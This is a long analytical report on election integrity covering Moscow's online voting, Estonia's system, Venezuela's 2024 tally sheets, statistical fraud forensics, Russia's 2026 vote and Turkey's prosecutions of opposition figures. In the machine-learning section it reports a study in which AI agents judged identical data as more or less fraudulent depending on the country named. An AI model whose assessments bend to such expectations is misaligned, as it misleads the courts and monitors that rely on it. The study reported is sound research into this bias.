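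Moscow divided its decryption key into five parts. RTVI's *Стала известна явка на электронное голосование в Москве* (2026) names the holders: two election officials, the chairman of the city parliament, the head of a council of Moscow's municipalities, and the head of the city's public observation headquarters. The federal system's key had seven parts, any five of which were enough to decrypt the votes, according to Pogled.info's *Русия започва да гласува*. Dividing a key stops any one holder from reading the votes early. It offers little protection against the government if all the holders answer to the government, and it doesn't prevent extra ballots, because anyone can encrypt a ballot with the public key.

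Moscow's paper voting also depended on the electronic system. On the last day, polling stations across the city stopped issuing paper ballots for hours because of what officials called a computer error, while electronic voting continued. Opposition supporters suspected an attempt to push people away from paper. According to RTVI, officials said that the delays were brief and that they were caused by cyberattacks against the electronic voter list, which also controls when paper ballots can be issued. The Russian authorities attributed the attacks to Ukraine but published no evidence that outsiders could check.

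### Estonia's better version

Estonia shows that online voting can be more transparent than this. It has offered internet voting to its whole electorate since 2005, and just over half of voters in the 2023 parliamentary election used it. A voter signs the encrypted ballot with a state identity card. The computer then displays a QR code, which a phone app uses to fetch the ballot from the server and show which candidate it contains. Voters who were under pressure can replace their online vote by voting again online or on paper, and only the last online vote counts if they don't vote on paper. An employer who has watched someone vote online therefore cannot be sure that the vote will count. Since 2017, officials have also been able to shuffle the ballots and prove to auditors that they decrypted them correctly.

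Security researchers still find weaknesses in Estonia's system. Drew Springall, Alex Halderman and colleagues observed the 2013 local elections, rebuilt the system in a laboratory and showed that a foreign state or a dishonest insider could change votes. The later proofs of decryption address part of this criticism, since a corrupted counting server could no longer change the total unnoticed. In 2021 the cryptographer Olivier Pereira showed that a virus on a voter's computer could exploit the right to vote again, so that the voter would check one ballot while a different one counted. Only about one voter in 20 uses the phone check. Estonia also does not publish the full set of encrypted ballots, so ordinary voters must rely on the auditors for the final step.

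These criticisms became a political issue in 2023, when the far-right party EKRE did much better on paper than online and asked the Supreme Court to annul the online votes. The court refused. Moscow had a similar gap in 2021, and in both places the cause could be that online voters differ from paper voters. Estonia had better evidence for its result, because auditors outside the ruling party could check the decryption. A government that took control of the auditors and the courts could remove most of that protection without changing the software.

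### Venezuela's paper trail

The voting machines in Venezuela's polling stations produce two kinds of paper record. A fingerprint scan unlocks the machine, the voter chooses a candidate on a touchscreen, and the machine prints a slip that the voter checks and puts in a box. When voting ends, the machine prints a tally sheet with its totals, a digital signature and a QR code containing the same figures. It then sends the results to the National Electoral Council over networks run by state companies. Party witnesses are entitled to copies of the tally sheet.

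Poll workers then choose some of the boxes at random and count the slips in public. The rules call for checking about 55 per cent of the boxes, but *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition* (Kronick, 2024) cites a Venezuelan journalist who said the real share is probably closer to 30 per cent. Even with a random 30 per cent check, if someone rigged just 20 machines, the chance that all of them would escape is less than one in a thousand.

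How the boxes are chosen matters more than how many are counted. In the 2004 recall referendum, the council picked the boxes itself and planned to count only 1 per cent of them. A random 1 per cent sample would almost certainly have detected rigging on 1,000 machines, but this sample was not random, and doubts about the vote have lasted two decades. Poll workers now draw lots at the polling station after voting ends, so nobody can know in advance which machines will be checked.

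On the night of 28 July 2024, the council announced that President Nicolás Maduro had beaten the opposition's Edmundo González. It published no results for individual machines, blaming a cyberattack, and cancelled all three remaining audits. One would have compared the central totals with the machines' memories, the tally sheets and the paper slips. The Carter Center found the first claims of an attack on the voting network implausible, because the council had described that network as isolated from the internet. If its website was down, the council could still have given the parties the figures on a flash drive.

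The opposition had expected something like this. Its volunteers collected sheets from more than 80 per cent of the machines, and it posted the scans online. Several groups then tested them:

- Garcia Cano, Goodman and Kastanis (2024), in *Vote tallies provided by Venezuela opposition casts doubt on official election results*, report that the Associated Press wrote a program to decode the QR codes on almost 24,000 sheets. The agency could not confirm that the sheets themselves were authentic.
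- MOE Colombia's *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents* (2024), by a Colombian election-monitoring group, compared at least 100 images with the database and found no errors. It also checked at least 100 sheets for repeated signatures and found one case where signatures looked similar.
- The Carter Center examined original sheets and found the council's security paper, signatures and codes. It also compared the figures for 100 randomly chosen polling stations with the photographs and found no discrepancies. A clean sample of that size makes an error rate above about 3 per cent unlikely.

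The table sets their totals beside the official ones.

| Source of the count | Share of tally sheets | González | Maduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral council, 2 August | 96.9%, none published | 5,326,104 (43.2%) | 6,408,844 (52.0%) |
| MOE Colombia | 73.1% | 6,392,350 (67.2%) | 2,891,553 (30.4%) |
| Associated Press | 79% | 6.89 million (67%) | 3.13 million (31%) |
| Carter Center | 81.7% | 7,156,462 (67.1%) | 3,241,461 (30.4%) |
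| Kronick | 82.8% | 7,303,480 (67.1%) | 3,316,142 (30.5%) |

The four collected totals agree because they come from the same set of sheets, so they do not independently confirm the result. AltaVista, a civil-society project, did its own count, using sheets from 997 voting centres in a sample it had chosen before the election. It estimated 66.1 per cent for González and 31.4 per cent for Maduro.

The Carter Center calculated that González would still have won, by 50.2 per cent to 47.8, if every registered voter at the stations with missing sheets had voted for Maduro. The available sheets and the official result also cannot both be correct. The official figures give González a million fewer votes than MOE Colombia found on only 73 per cent of the sheets, and counting more sheets cannot lower a candidate's total.

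Maduro's side argued that tally sheets lacked required signatures. But Garcia Cano and colleagues note that soldiers, police and ruling-party loyalists had kept some opposition representatives from entering polling stations and signing.

Kronick points out that a successful opposition fraud would have required someone to program the machines to print correct slips for voters but false totals on the tally sheets. The public hand counts would then have disagreed with the sheets in thousands of places. Opposition witnesses supplied several dozen photographs of hand-count forms, and every legible one matched its tally sheet. Those witnesses had an interest in the result, so the stronger evidence is that the government produced nothing to show that the opposition's figures were wrong. It had the official hand-count forms, and its own witnesses were entitled to copies of the tally sheets.

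### Keys, data and paper

Venezuela had used much the same system for 20 years. After Maduro's narrow victory in 2013, the council expanded the hand count to every box, and the slips matched the machine counts except for a tiny number that voters had taken away. In 2017, tally sheets exposed false official figures in the election for governor of Bolívar state. The technology could also reveal fraud in 2024, but it could not make the council publish the results or put González in office.

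Kronick suggests that Hugo Chávez chose a system with a paper trail because he had a majority and wanted to defend his victories against accusations of fraud. The paper trail became a danger to his successor, Maduro, who had lost that majority. An incumbent who expects to lose is better off with a system like Moscow's, where there is no paper trail and he controls the data.

Design still matters, mainly because it determines who gets a copy of the evidence and when. Venezuela's machines could print the tally sheets before sending anything to the council, and thousands of people could carry them home. Moscow's 2019 blockchain let outsiders copy the evidence for a few hours, and Meduza did. By 2026 outsiders could no longer do this, although the city still described its blockchain as a safeguard. Better encryption would not have helped, since the people who ran the system could decide what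 outsiders saw.

Paper slips help safeguard the count, but voters can also keep them as proof of how they voted. Some Venezuelan voters may have done this to show that they had voted for the government.

### Where AI could help or harm

None of the accounts of these elections documents a decisive use of AI. The Associated Press decoded QR codes with ordinary software because the codes already contained the figures in machine-readable form. AI would be more useful in countries where officials fill in tally sheets by hand. It could read photographs of the sheets from thousands of polling stations on election night, and people could check a random sample for errors. It might also have read some of the 2,580 Venezuelan images that were too poor in quality for MOE Colombia's script.

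AI can also generate convincing images of false tally sheets. A government could use them to discredit the genuine sheets, or publish a rival set that adds up to the result it claims. Statistical tests might not expose well-made forgeries, so Kronick recommends comparing both sets with the handwritten forms from the hand count, which all the witnesses sign. Printing the original tally sheets on security paper would also help expose forgeries.

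AI tools that search software for flaws could do work like Gaudry and Golovnev's faster, but outside researchers can use them only if officials publish the code. Secrecy does not necessarily keep attackers out. Before the 2026 vote, hackers broke into the company that developed Russia's general election system, which is separate from the online voting platform. They gave journalists nearly 200 gigabytes of documents, correspondence and recorded calls, according to *Russia's Digital Elections System Creation and Vulnerabilities Disclosed* (Feoktistov, 2026). AI could help journalists or a hostile state quickly search such a leak for weaknesses.

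If AI makes cyberattacks more common, it will also make false claims of an attack more believable. Venezuela's electoral council used such a claim to explain why it published no detailed results, and Moscow officials used one to explain delays in issuing paper ballots. Copies of the results outside the government's control protect against both real and invented attacks, because people can still add up the votes when the central computers are down.

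At a congress in November 2026, Russian election observers proposed using AI to help monitor elections. One observer told Radio 1 that people should still make any finding with legal consequences. But software that looks for anomalies can only examine the data it receives, and in Moscow the authorities choose which data to release.

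## Statistical forensics: finding fraud in published results

When a government keeps outsiders from inspecting the ballots and the software, they can still study the results it publishes. Election forensics is the statistical study of these results for signs of fraud. It needs results from individual polling stations, because fraud that is invisible in a national total may leave a pattern across thousands of local ones. Researchers often study Russia, where the authorities have published results for almost every polling station and have repeatedly been accused of falsifying them (Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov, 2014, *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints*).

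### Turnout and the comet tail

Stuffing a ballot box raises both turnout and the vote share of the party that benefits. An analyst can look for this by plotting every polling station on a graph, with turnout along the bottom and the governing party's share up the side. Stations without stuffing form a compact core, and stuffed ones stretch away from it towards high turnout and a high share, like the tail of a comet. The physicist Sergey Shpilkin began analysing Russian elections this way in 2007, using an approach that the American diplomat John Brady Kiesling had developed, according to Meduza's *Novaya Gazeta Europe* (2026).

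Shpilkin's method also estimates how many votes officials added. The table shows five invented polling stations with 1,000 registered voters each.

| Station | Turnout | Governing party | Other parties | Governing party's share | Estimated votes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | 133 | 247 | 35% | 0 |
| B | 40% | 140 | 260 | 35% | 0 |
| C | 42% | 147 | 273 | 35% | 0 |
| D | 60% | 340 | 260 | 57% | 200 |
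| E | 80% | 540 | 260 | 68% | 400 |

1. Find the core, where the governing party's share does not rise with turnout. Here it is stations A, B and C.
2. Work out the ratio of votes in the core, which is 35 for the governing party to every 65 for the others.
3. Assume that the other parties' votes are genuine everywhere, and use the ratio to predict the governing party's votes. At station D, 260 × 35/65 = 140.
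4. Subtract the prediction from the official figure. At station D, 340 − 140 = 200 votes added.

Officially, the governing party won 1,300 of 2,600 votes, or 50 per cent. Without the 600 added votes, it won 700 of 2,000, or 35 per cent.

The corrected result always equals the party's share in the core, so its accuracy depends on choosing the core well. Honest voters can also produce a tail. Suppose a village has many older people who support the government and vote more often than city dwellers. Its polling station records 360 genuine votes for the governing party and 240 for the others. The method would predict 129 votes for the governing party and wrongly count the other 231 as fraud.

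The method can also miss fraud. If officials move votes from one party to another, turnout stays the same and the station does not appear in the tail. If they cheat almost everywhere, no core of honest stations is left for comparison. In Russia's 2024 presidential election, Vladimir Putin officially won 87 per cent of the vote on a turnout of 77 per cent. Meduza concluded that the fraud was too widespread for anyone to estimate the number of stolen votes.

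### Too many round percentages

People who invent figures tend to choose round numbers. Kobak and colleagues looked for this pattern in seven Russian federal elections between 2000 and 2012. They counted the polling stations where turnout or the winner's share was within 0.05 percentage points of a whole percentage. By chance, each figure should be that close about one time in ten, so roughly 19 per cent of stations should have at least one such figure.

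The number of whole percentages expected by chance depends on the size of the stations. At a station with 100 voters, for example, every possible turnout is a whole percentage. The researchers accounted for this by simulating each election 10,000 times. Each simulated voter decided independently whether to vote and for whom, with probabilities set by the station's official turnout and vote share. This preserved the real differences between places but smoothed out any artificial excess of whole percentages.

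The 2000 and 2003 elections looked normal. From 2004 onwards, every election had more polling stations with round percentages than any of its 10,000 simulations. The excess was usually about 1,000 stations, but reached almost 2,000 in 2008, and it was concentrated in certain regions.

Careless counting cannot easily explain the excess of stations at whole percentages, because the official forms record numbers of ballots and have no space for percentages. To report a turnout of 70 per cent at a station with 974 voters, someone has to work out that 682 people should have voted. Leaving out stations whose ballot counts ended in zero barely reduced the excess, and there was no similar excess at half-percentages such as 70.5.

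This evidence is harder to dismiss than a comet tail, because rural voting habits do not explain why results cluster at round percentages. But it cannot show how many votes were false, and it misses fraud by officials who chose numbers that were not round.

### Why Benford's law is weak here

Many sets of numbers follow Benford's law, under which the chance that a number begins with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d). In such a set, about 30 per cent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. Auditors use the law to look for invented payments.

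Benford's law works best when the numbers range from very small to very large, but polling stations tend to be of similar size. Suppose 1,000 people vote at every station and a candidate wins between 40 and 60 per cent at each. All the candidate's totals will begin with 4, 5 or 6, so even an honest count will be far from the pattern the law predicts.

Some researchers therefore test the second digit instead. In *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011) tried such tests on elections they knew or believed to be clean or fraudulent, and found them no more accurate than a coin toss. The political scientist Walter Mebane, who developed the second-digit test, objected in *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"* that their simulations did not resemble real elections, but he accepted that the test's usefulness was still an open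 question. Atlas Obscura reports that when two other researchers applied the test to Germany's 2009 election, it signalled fraud even though there had been no serious complaints.

*What the Numbers Say* (Beber and Scacco, 2012) proposes another digit test, which checks whether too many counts end in certain digits, such as zero. It avoids the problem of similar-sized stations, but it may also flag counts that tired officials rounded without meaning to help anyone.

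### Models of ballot stuffing

*It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting* (Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues, 2012) uses a statistical model to estimate how common ballot stuffing is. The model assumes that turnout and vote shares in an honest election roughly follow a bell curve. It then simulates ballot stuffing at different fractions of polling stations to find the fraction that best reproduces the published results. The researchers found that systematic stuffing explained the irregularities in Russian elections well.

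Researchers have applied the same approach to Turkey. *Election forensic analysis of the Turkish Constitutional Referendum 2017* (2017) found significant signs of both ballot stuffing and pressure on voters, and concluded that these practices had decided the outcome of the referendum, which gave the president executive power. That conclusion depends on the model's assumptions about what an honest vote looks like, so it is less certain than the irregularities.

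By Turkey's 2023 presidential election, the stuffing test no longer found significant evidence of stuffing, but support still swung sharply in remote areas, according to *Forensic analysis of the Turkey 2023 presidential election reveals extreme vote swings* (2023). Passing the test makes large-scale stuffing unlikely but provides little evidence about other kinds of fraud.

### Russia's election of September 2026

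HotNews.ro's *Scorul real obținut în alegeri de partidul lui Putin* reports that the official vote share of United Russia, the country's ruling party, rose from 49.8 per cent in the 2021 parliamentary election to 57.8 per cent in 2026. Two independent Russian outlets, Novaya Gazeta Europe and iStories, used Shpilkin's method to estimate that the party had really won 34 or 35 per cent.

Khairutdinov (2026), in *About 60% of Paper Votes for United Russia Might be Fabricated*, explains how iStories concluded that about 18.4 million of the party's 30 million paper votes may have been false. The outlet defined the core as stations with turnout of 20 to 29 per cent. It left out online votes and all of Moscow, where about 80 per cent of voters used the electronic system and officials did not break down those votes by polling station.

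Novaya Gazeta Europe also left out Moscow and several regions where it suspected officials of moving votes between parties, according to The Insider's *Novaya Gazeta Europe analysis shows Putin’s party would have won only 34%*. The analyst Boris Ovchinnikov worked from the first 20,000 published results, as *Руски анализатор видя 55% измама в гласовете за партията на Путин* reports. UNN's *System's Agony* includes an assessment by Roman Udot, a former leader of the election-monitoring group Golos.

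| Source of the estimate | Evidence | Estimate for United Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Novaya Gazeta Europe | Shpilkin's method, without Moscow and several other regions | 34% of the vote |
| iStories | Shpilkin's method on 94% of the count, without Moscow and online votes | 35% of the vote; 61% of its paper votes false |
| Ovchinnikov | About 23% of stations, without Moscow; inflated turnout only | 55% of its votes false |
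| Udot | General assessment | Official share about 20 points too high |

The estimates are closer than they look. Ovchinnikov estimated that 31 per cent of all votes in his sample were false and assumed they all went to United Russia. Without those votes, the party has about 37 per cent. He considered this cautious, because the stations that report first tend to be more loyal to the government. But the estimates are not independent, because they use the same official data and mostly the same idea.

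Analysts using other methods disagree more. In *Here's How We Know Russia's Elections Were Fixed* (2026), Ivan Shukshin, a former student of Shpilkin's, puts the range of estimates at 9 million to 18 million false votes. On the iStories totals, removing 9 million votes would leave United Russia with about 49 per cent, and removing 18 million would leave about 36 per cent. The fraud was enormous either way, but on the lower estimate United Russia would still be by far the largest party.

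Meduza compared results from 82,124 stations with those from 2021 and found that the core had shrunk and the tail had become much denser. United Russia's share in the core rose from about 30 to about 35 per cent. If the count in the core was honest, the gap between the official and real results grew from about 20 points to 23. That count may not have been entirely honest, and even an accurate one would not show how people would have voted if the authorities had let every party stand.

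Meduza distinguishes an anomaly, which is a departure from the voting behaviour that analysts expect, whatever its cause, from falsification, which is a crime. Proving falsification requires evidence of what someone did, and Russian courts do not accept statistical arguments as proof. Meduza notes that abnormal turnout at a polling station can disappear when an observer is present, which is better evidence of fraud than the anomaly alone. Libertatea's *Cât ar fi obținut, de fapt, partidul lui Putin la alegeri?* reports that Ella Pamfilova of the Central Election Commission said officials had found only two cases of fraud in the whole country.

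### Votes that changed parties

Documents from Moscow are harder to explain away. An election commission member at polling station 2700 obtained a copy of the original tally sheet, and Meduza's *Election analyst Ivan Shukshin says Moscow precinct results are being rewritten* (2026) compares it with the figures officials later entered in the national system.

| Party | Original tally sheet | Official entry |
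|---|---|---|
| United Russia | 21.5% | 86.8% |
| Communist Party | 28.2% | 2.5% |
| New People | 29.5% | 2.0% |

Shukshin found 73 changes to published Moscow results. In every case officials had moved votes between parties rather than stuffing ballots. Moving votes doesn't change turnout, so he avoided Shpilkin's method, which relies on changes in turnout.

United Russia did not always gain from the fraud. At four stations in the Mozhaisky district, officials took 1,000 votes from it and gave half to the Communists and half to A Just Russia, a smaller party, according to Actualno's *Методика на изборни измами* (2026). About 60,000 votes for A Just Russia also appeared in the national figures on 21 September, just enough to lift it over the 5 per cent threshold for seats. Shukshin thinks the Kremlin wanted to give United Russia a large majority and keep the same parties in parliament.

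These changes undermine the assumption that other parties' votes are genuine. At stations with turnout above about 82 per cent, the other parties even lost as many votes as United Russia gained. Ovchinnikov suspects that officials there filled in the forms without regard to the ballots. Meduza (2026) reports that Leonid Volkov, an opposition politician, argued for similar reasons that Shpilkin's method no longer suited Russia in 2026. The 34 and 35 per cent estimates are therefore best read as approximate results for the stations where people still counted paper ballots fairly honestly.

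### The rounding anomaly in Venezuela

Analysts found a problem with the first official result of Venezuela's 2024 presidential election using only three numbers. The electoral council announced each candidate's votes and percentage, out of a total of 10,058,774 votes. The percentages matched the vote counts far more exactly than would be likely in a genuine count.

| Candidate | Announced share | Share × total votes | Announced votes |
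|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolás Maduro | 51.2% | 5,150,092.29 | 5,150,092 |
| Edmundo González | 44.2% | 4,445,978.11 | 4,445,978 |
| All others | 4.6% | 462,703.60 | 462,704 |

About 10,000 different vote counts round to 51.2 per cent, and the council announced the one closest to exactly 51.2. The chance of this is about one in 10,000. The chance of it happening for both this count and González's is about one in 100 million (10,000 × 10,000). The total for the others follows by subtraction, so it doesn't lower the chance further. The statistician Andrew Gelman simulated a million elections and never got such a result, KVIA reports.

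Somebody almost certainly worked out the announced vote counts from the percentages, rather than taking them from a direct count. They might have invented the percentages, but a clerk could also have received genuine percentages, already rounded, and multiplied them by the total to fill in missing vote counts. The calculation cannot distinguish fraud from this shortcut.

Newspapers missed this distinction. The mathematician Terence Tao said that such numbers would arise naturally only once in 100 million times. The headline of Diario de Los Andes' *Terence Tao, ganador del Nobel de Matemáticas* presented this as the probability that the results were authentic. Estimating that probability also requires knowing how often honest and dishonest election officials produce such numbers in other ways.

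The tally sheets that opposition witnesses collected were much stronger evidence, because they showed the votes cast at each machine. Mebane analyzed that data statistically and found that there may have been no fraudulent votes for González, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Machine Learning to Verify Maduro's Loss* (2024). Nobody could run the same test on the government's results, because the government did not publish them by machine.

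### Machine learning as a detective

The clearest documented use of AI in election forensics is in *The Fingerprints of Fraud* (Cantú 2019), which studies images of more than 50,000 tally sheets from Mexico's 1988 presidential election, which the long-ruling party officially won. Officials had filled in the sheets by hand, and people would have needed a very long time to check them all for signs of tampering.

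Cantú used a convolutional neural network, a type of AI that learns to recognise visual patterns from examples. He trained it on sheets that people had already labelled clean or altered, then used it to classify the rest. He found blatant alterations on about a third of the sheets. They were more common at polling stations where the opposition had no representative, which makes innocent corrections a less likely explanation.

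His figure does not mean that a third of the votes were false, because an altered sheet might change many votes or only a few. The network also could not detect sheets that had been replaced with neat forgeries. Mistakes on tally sheets are common even without fraud. In *The Quality of Vote Tallies* (2020), Challú, Seira and Simpser found inconsistencies at over 40 per cent of polling stations in five later Mexican elections. The errors did not appear to favour any party, and were more common where poll workers had less education or more work.

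Newer AI agents can choose and run the statistical tests themselves, but their expectations can influence what they find. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four such agents invented election data in which fraud had added about 0.9 percentage points to the winner's margin, and asked them to decide whether it had added more than 0.5. The numbers stayed the same whether Yang told the agents that the data came from the United States, Venezuela or an unnamed country.

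The agents were most likely to find fraud when they thought the data came from Venezuela and least likely when they thought it came from the United States. Venezuela's record makes suspicion reasonable, but a court or election monitor that wants an assessment of the data could get one based partly on the country's reputation. Removing the names of the country and candidates before the analysis would reduce this problem, unless the agent could still recognise the election. The bias also depends on the model, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was affected less than the other three.

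### Could AI make false results look natural?

Forensic tests work partly because the people who falsify results are careless. In Russia in 2026, an unusual number of polling stations reported a turnout of exactly 30 per cent on the first day, 40 per cent on the second and 85 per cent on the third. In one part of Dagestan, neighbouring stations reported the same turnout to a hundredth of a per cent. A random number generator would have avoided both patterns, but local officials may see no reason to use one when their superiors reward them for reaching a target and the courts ignore statistical evidence.

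A more careful government could use AI to generate false results that resemble those of an honest election. A model trained on past results could learn how turnout and party support usually vary from place to place, then produce a set with no comet tail and no excess of round numbers. This is a projection, and a successful case would be hard to recognise. The government would also have to stop thousands of local officials from adding their own cruder fraud.

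Results that look natural must still agree with evidence outside the government's control. Suppose the government changes the figures at 2,000 polling stations, and witnesses hold genuine copies of the results from a random 1 per cent of all stations. The witnesses would expect to find about 20 false results, and the chance of finding none is about two in a billion. The government can reduce its risk of being caught by keeping witnesses out and falsifying results only where nobody has a copy. Ovchinnikov believes Moscow officials did much the same in 2026, writing whatever they liked where there were no genuine observers.

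Copies of polling-place records helped Mexico's opposition in the 1989 race for governor of Baja California. Its candidate, Ernesto Ruffo, claimed victory the next day, before the official count, using documents from 989 of the 1,168 polling places. The Texas Observer (1993) reports that a senior figure in the ruling party quickly accepted the result, which made it difficult for local officials to announce a different one.

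A polling station's results can also be checked against its neighbours'. Mexico divides voters in the same precinct between polling stations by surname, so the stations should have similar turnout. Cantú (2014) used this to look for fraud in the 2010 governor elections and found irregularities in three states. A forger who changed one station's results would have to change its neighbours' results to match, which increases the risk of contradicting a witness's copy.

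More detailed records are even harder to fake. *Statistical study of the transcript of vote counts in multi-member constituencies* (Podlazov and Makarov, 2025) presents tests that use a transcript of the votes on each ballot in Russian municipal elections. A bundle of stuffed ballots can leave a suspicious run of similar votes in the transcript, even if the polling station's total looks normal.

A government can make fraud harder to detect by publishing less data. Russia published Moscow's electronic votes without a breakdown by polling station, and it released no station results for the occupied parts of Ukraine, which Ovchinnikov calls "black boxes". With only a total, analysts cannot look for a comet tail or compare neighbouring stations. Withholding data attracts suspicion, but it is easier and more reliable than using AI to fabricate thousands of convincing results.

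### False accusations

Poor statistics can also make an honest election look stolen. After the 2020 American presidential election, several websites used Benford's law to accuse Democrats of fraud. Some cited Gupta's *DIY Election Fraud Analysis Using Benford's Law* (2020). Its editor then added a note rejecting the websites' claims and pointing out that they had ignored Republican victories in House and Senate races in the same election.

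False claims circulate even when there is good evidence of fraud. Social media users said the percentages in Venezuela's 2024 result added up to 109. Full Fact's *No, the total percentage of votes in the Venezuelan election did not* explains that they had counted the minor candidates' combined 4.6 per cent as if three of them had each won it. Such mistakes help a government dismiss its more careful critics.

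Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly signalling fraud, and an analyst runs 20 independent tests on an honest election, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. AI agents can run hundreds of tests in minutes, so an incumbent who loses could easily produce a statistical excuse for rejecting the result.

Analysts can guard against this by choosing their method before they see the votes. Figueiredo, Gomez Duarte and colleagues (2024) did so for the AltaVista count in Venezuela. They used earlier results to sort polling stations into seven groups, ranging from most pro-opposition to most pro-government, and drew a sample from every group. They published the plan on election day, so nobody could accuse them of picking stations to get the answer they wanted.

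## Turkey: removing opponents through the courts

Turkey's opposition can win elections. In the local elections of March 2024, the Republican People's Party (CHP) took 37.8 per cent of the national vote and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) took 35.5 per cent. The AKP lost its lead for the first time in 22 years, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Since then, prosecutors have charged dozens of elected opposition officials, and courts have jailed the CHP's presidential candidate and removed the party's leader.

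### Choosing whom to charge

Selective prosecution means charging some people for conduct that the authorities overlook in others. It works best where many people break the rules. Suppose two parties have 100 mayors each, and 30 on each side have broken the law on public contracts. Prosecutors charge 20 of the opposition's mayors and one of the government's. The courts could convict all 21 on sound evidence, yet the opposition would lose a fifth of its mayors and the government only 1%. Each case would still look like an ordinary prosecution, because the court has to decide whether the defendant broke the law and usually doesn't consider who else did.

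A defendant may therefore be guilty and still have been charged for political reasons. The best test of political motive would compare how often prosecutors charge officials of each party for similar conduct. The evidence from Turkey is less direct and consists mostly of the timing of the cases, the careers of the people who brought them and the quality of the evidence against the defendants.

### The cases against Ekrem İmamoğlu

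İmamoğlu won the race for mayor of Istanbul in March 2019 by about 13,600 votes. The election board annulled the result, and he won the rerun by 800,000 votes, according to Outlook India. He won again in 2024.

In February 2025 Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul, announced that he would run for president. The next day, prosecutors began investigating whether his university diploma was false. Presidential candidates must have a degree, and on 18 March Istanbul University annulled İmamoğlu's, citing irregularities in his transfer from a university in northern Cyprus in 1990. Police arrested him the following day. A court ordered his detention on 23 March, the day CHP members chose him as their candidate.

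The table lists the main proceedings. The hearing dates come from Daily Sabah's *Former Istanbul mayor's trial adjourned amid 8 releases* and Sabah's *Ekrem İmamoğlu ve Merdan Yanardağ'ın da yargılandığı casusluk davasında tutukluluklarına devam kararı* (2026).

| Subject | Allegation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Election board | He insulted its members | Prison sentence and political ban in 2022, under appeal |
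| Chief prosecutor | He insulted and threatened him | 20 months in prison, under appeal |
| Diploma | His transfer in 1990 was unlawful | Annulment upheld on appeal; separate forgery trial |
| Istanbul municipality | He led a criminal organisation that took bribes and rigged tenders | Trial of 436 people, resuming on 4 January |
| Espionage | He passed residents' data to foreign countries | Trial resuming on 23 December |
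| CHP congress | He helped to bribe delegates | Two years and one month in prison and a political ban, open to appeal |

A court imposed the last sentence on 18 November, and it takes effect only if higher courts confirm it. But Hürriyet Daily News reports that Turkey's top administrative court upheld the cancellation of his diploma the next day, which would keep him off the ballot even if he won every criminal appeal. Bringing many cases also protects the government against losing some of them. If four independent attempts to disqualify a candidate each had an even chance of success, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.

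In the municipality trial, prosecutors accuse İmamoğlu of 142 criminal acts and are seeking a sentence of at least 828 years. Human Rights Watch reports that most of the evidence comes from 15 secret witnesses and from defendants who hope for shorter sentences. When two of the secret witnesses testified in November, one said he had seen nothing himself and the other had no direct knowledge of the tenders, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *İmamoğlu's lawyer, 7 others released in Istanbul Municipality case*.

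İmamoğlu received the indictment and its annexes, some 80,000 pages, on six DVDs. The prison lets him use a computer for two hours a week, so reading them at a page a minute would take him nearly 13 years. The Council of Europe's *Türkiye*, a statement by its human rights commissioner, adds that courts scheduled hearings in three of his cases for the same day in July.

### Whether the courts are independent

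The government denies interfering in the judiciary, and some court decisions support that denial. A court acquitted İmamoğlu of earlier tender-rigging charges in 2024. In November 2026, judges released eight defendants in the municipality case, including his lawyer. Some complaints about the CHP congress came from the party's own delegates.

Akın Gürlek's career suggests the opposite. He was deputy justice minister until October 2024, when he became Istanbul's chief prosecutor and the investigations of the CHP began. He became justice minister in February 2026, after completing the investigations of İmamoğlu. The prosecutor İmamoğlu was convicted of insulting was Gürlek, who was overseeing the main investigation of him at the time.

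The European Court of Human Rights has asked Turkey to respond to İmamoğlu's complaint about his detention, bianet's *ECtHR notifies Turkey regarding İmamoğlu application* reports, but it has not yet ruled. In August 2026 it ruled on the case of Osman Kavala, a human rights defender in prison since 2017. The International Commission of Jurists' *Türkiye* (2026) says the judges found that Turkish courts had convicted him for an ulterior purpose. That ruling does not decide İmamoğlu's case, but it makes a general assurance that Turkey's courts are independent hard to accept.

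### Voter data as espionage

The espionage case concerns the kind of data that campaigns use to target voters. Prosecutors allege that data on 4.7 million users of a city app went abroad, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Jailed İstanbul mayor indicted in 'political espionage' case*. The pro-government Daily Sabah's *CHP-run municipality sold Istanbulites' data to foreigners* (2025) reports that city employees also shared files on about 11.3 million residents, including their polling details.

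İmamoğlu denies spying. He told the court that prosecutors were treating voter analysis and digital strategy as threats to national security, according to Halk TV's *Casusluk davasında üçüncü duruşma*. A leak on this scale would be a serious failure of data protection, but it would not by itself show that he was working for a foreign state. In September the national intelligence agency had still not answered the court's request for information, according to Yeniçağ's *Casusluk davasında üçüncü duruşma*.

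Human Rights Watch thinks the case is a way to keep İmamoğlu in jail even if the judges in the main trial release him. The case could also discourage opposition parties from using predictive targeting, which needs detailed data on voters, if collecting such data can lead to a charge of espionage. The governing party has little reason to fear prosecution and could keep using it.

### The ruling on the CHP congress

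On 21 May 2026 an Ankara appeal court annulled the CHP's congress of November 2023, where Özgür Özel had defeated the party's long-serving leader, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu. The court applied the doctrine of absolute nullity, which treats a legal act as though it had never happened. It therefore also annulled all the party's later congresses and put Kılıçdaroğlu, who had lost the 2023 presidential election to Erdoğan, back in charge.

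YetkinReport's *“Absolute Nullity” Blow to the CHP* says the ruling was the first by a Turkish court to remove a party leadership elected by delegates. The judges accepted allegations that İmamoğlu had won delegates over with money, jobs and places on candidate lists. A former senior judge objected that a civil court had no power to overturn elections held under the election board's authority. Gürlek said the ruling had strengthened citizens' confidence in democracy.

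The criminal case over the same congress ended in İmamoğlu's November sentence. Prosecutors said that municipalities had hired relatives of 24 delegates and that someone had handed out shopping cards worth 1.5 million lira, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkish court once again sentences Imamoğlu to prison over voting fraud*. The court convicted nine people and acquitted three, including the mayor of İzmir, Cemil Tugay, who had recently left the CHP for the AKP. His acquittal looks like a reward for switching parties, but the evidence against him may have been weaker.

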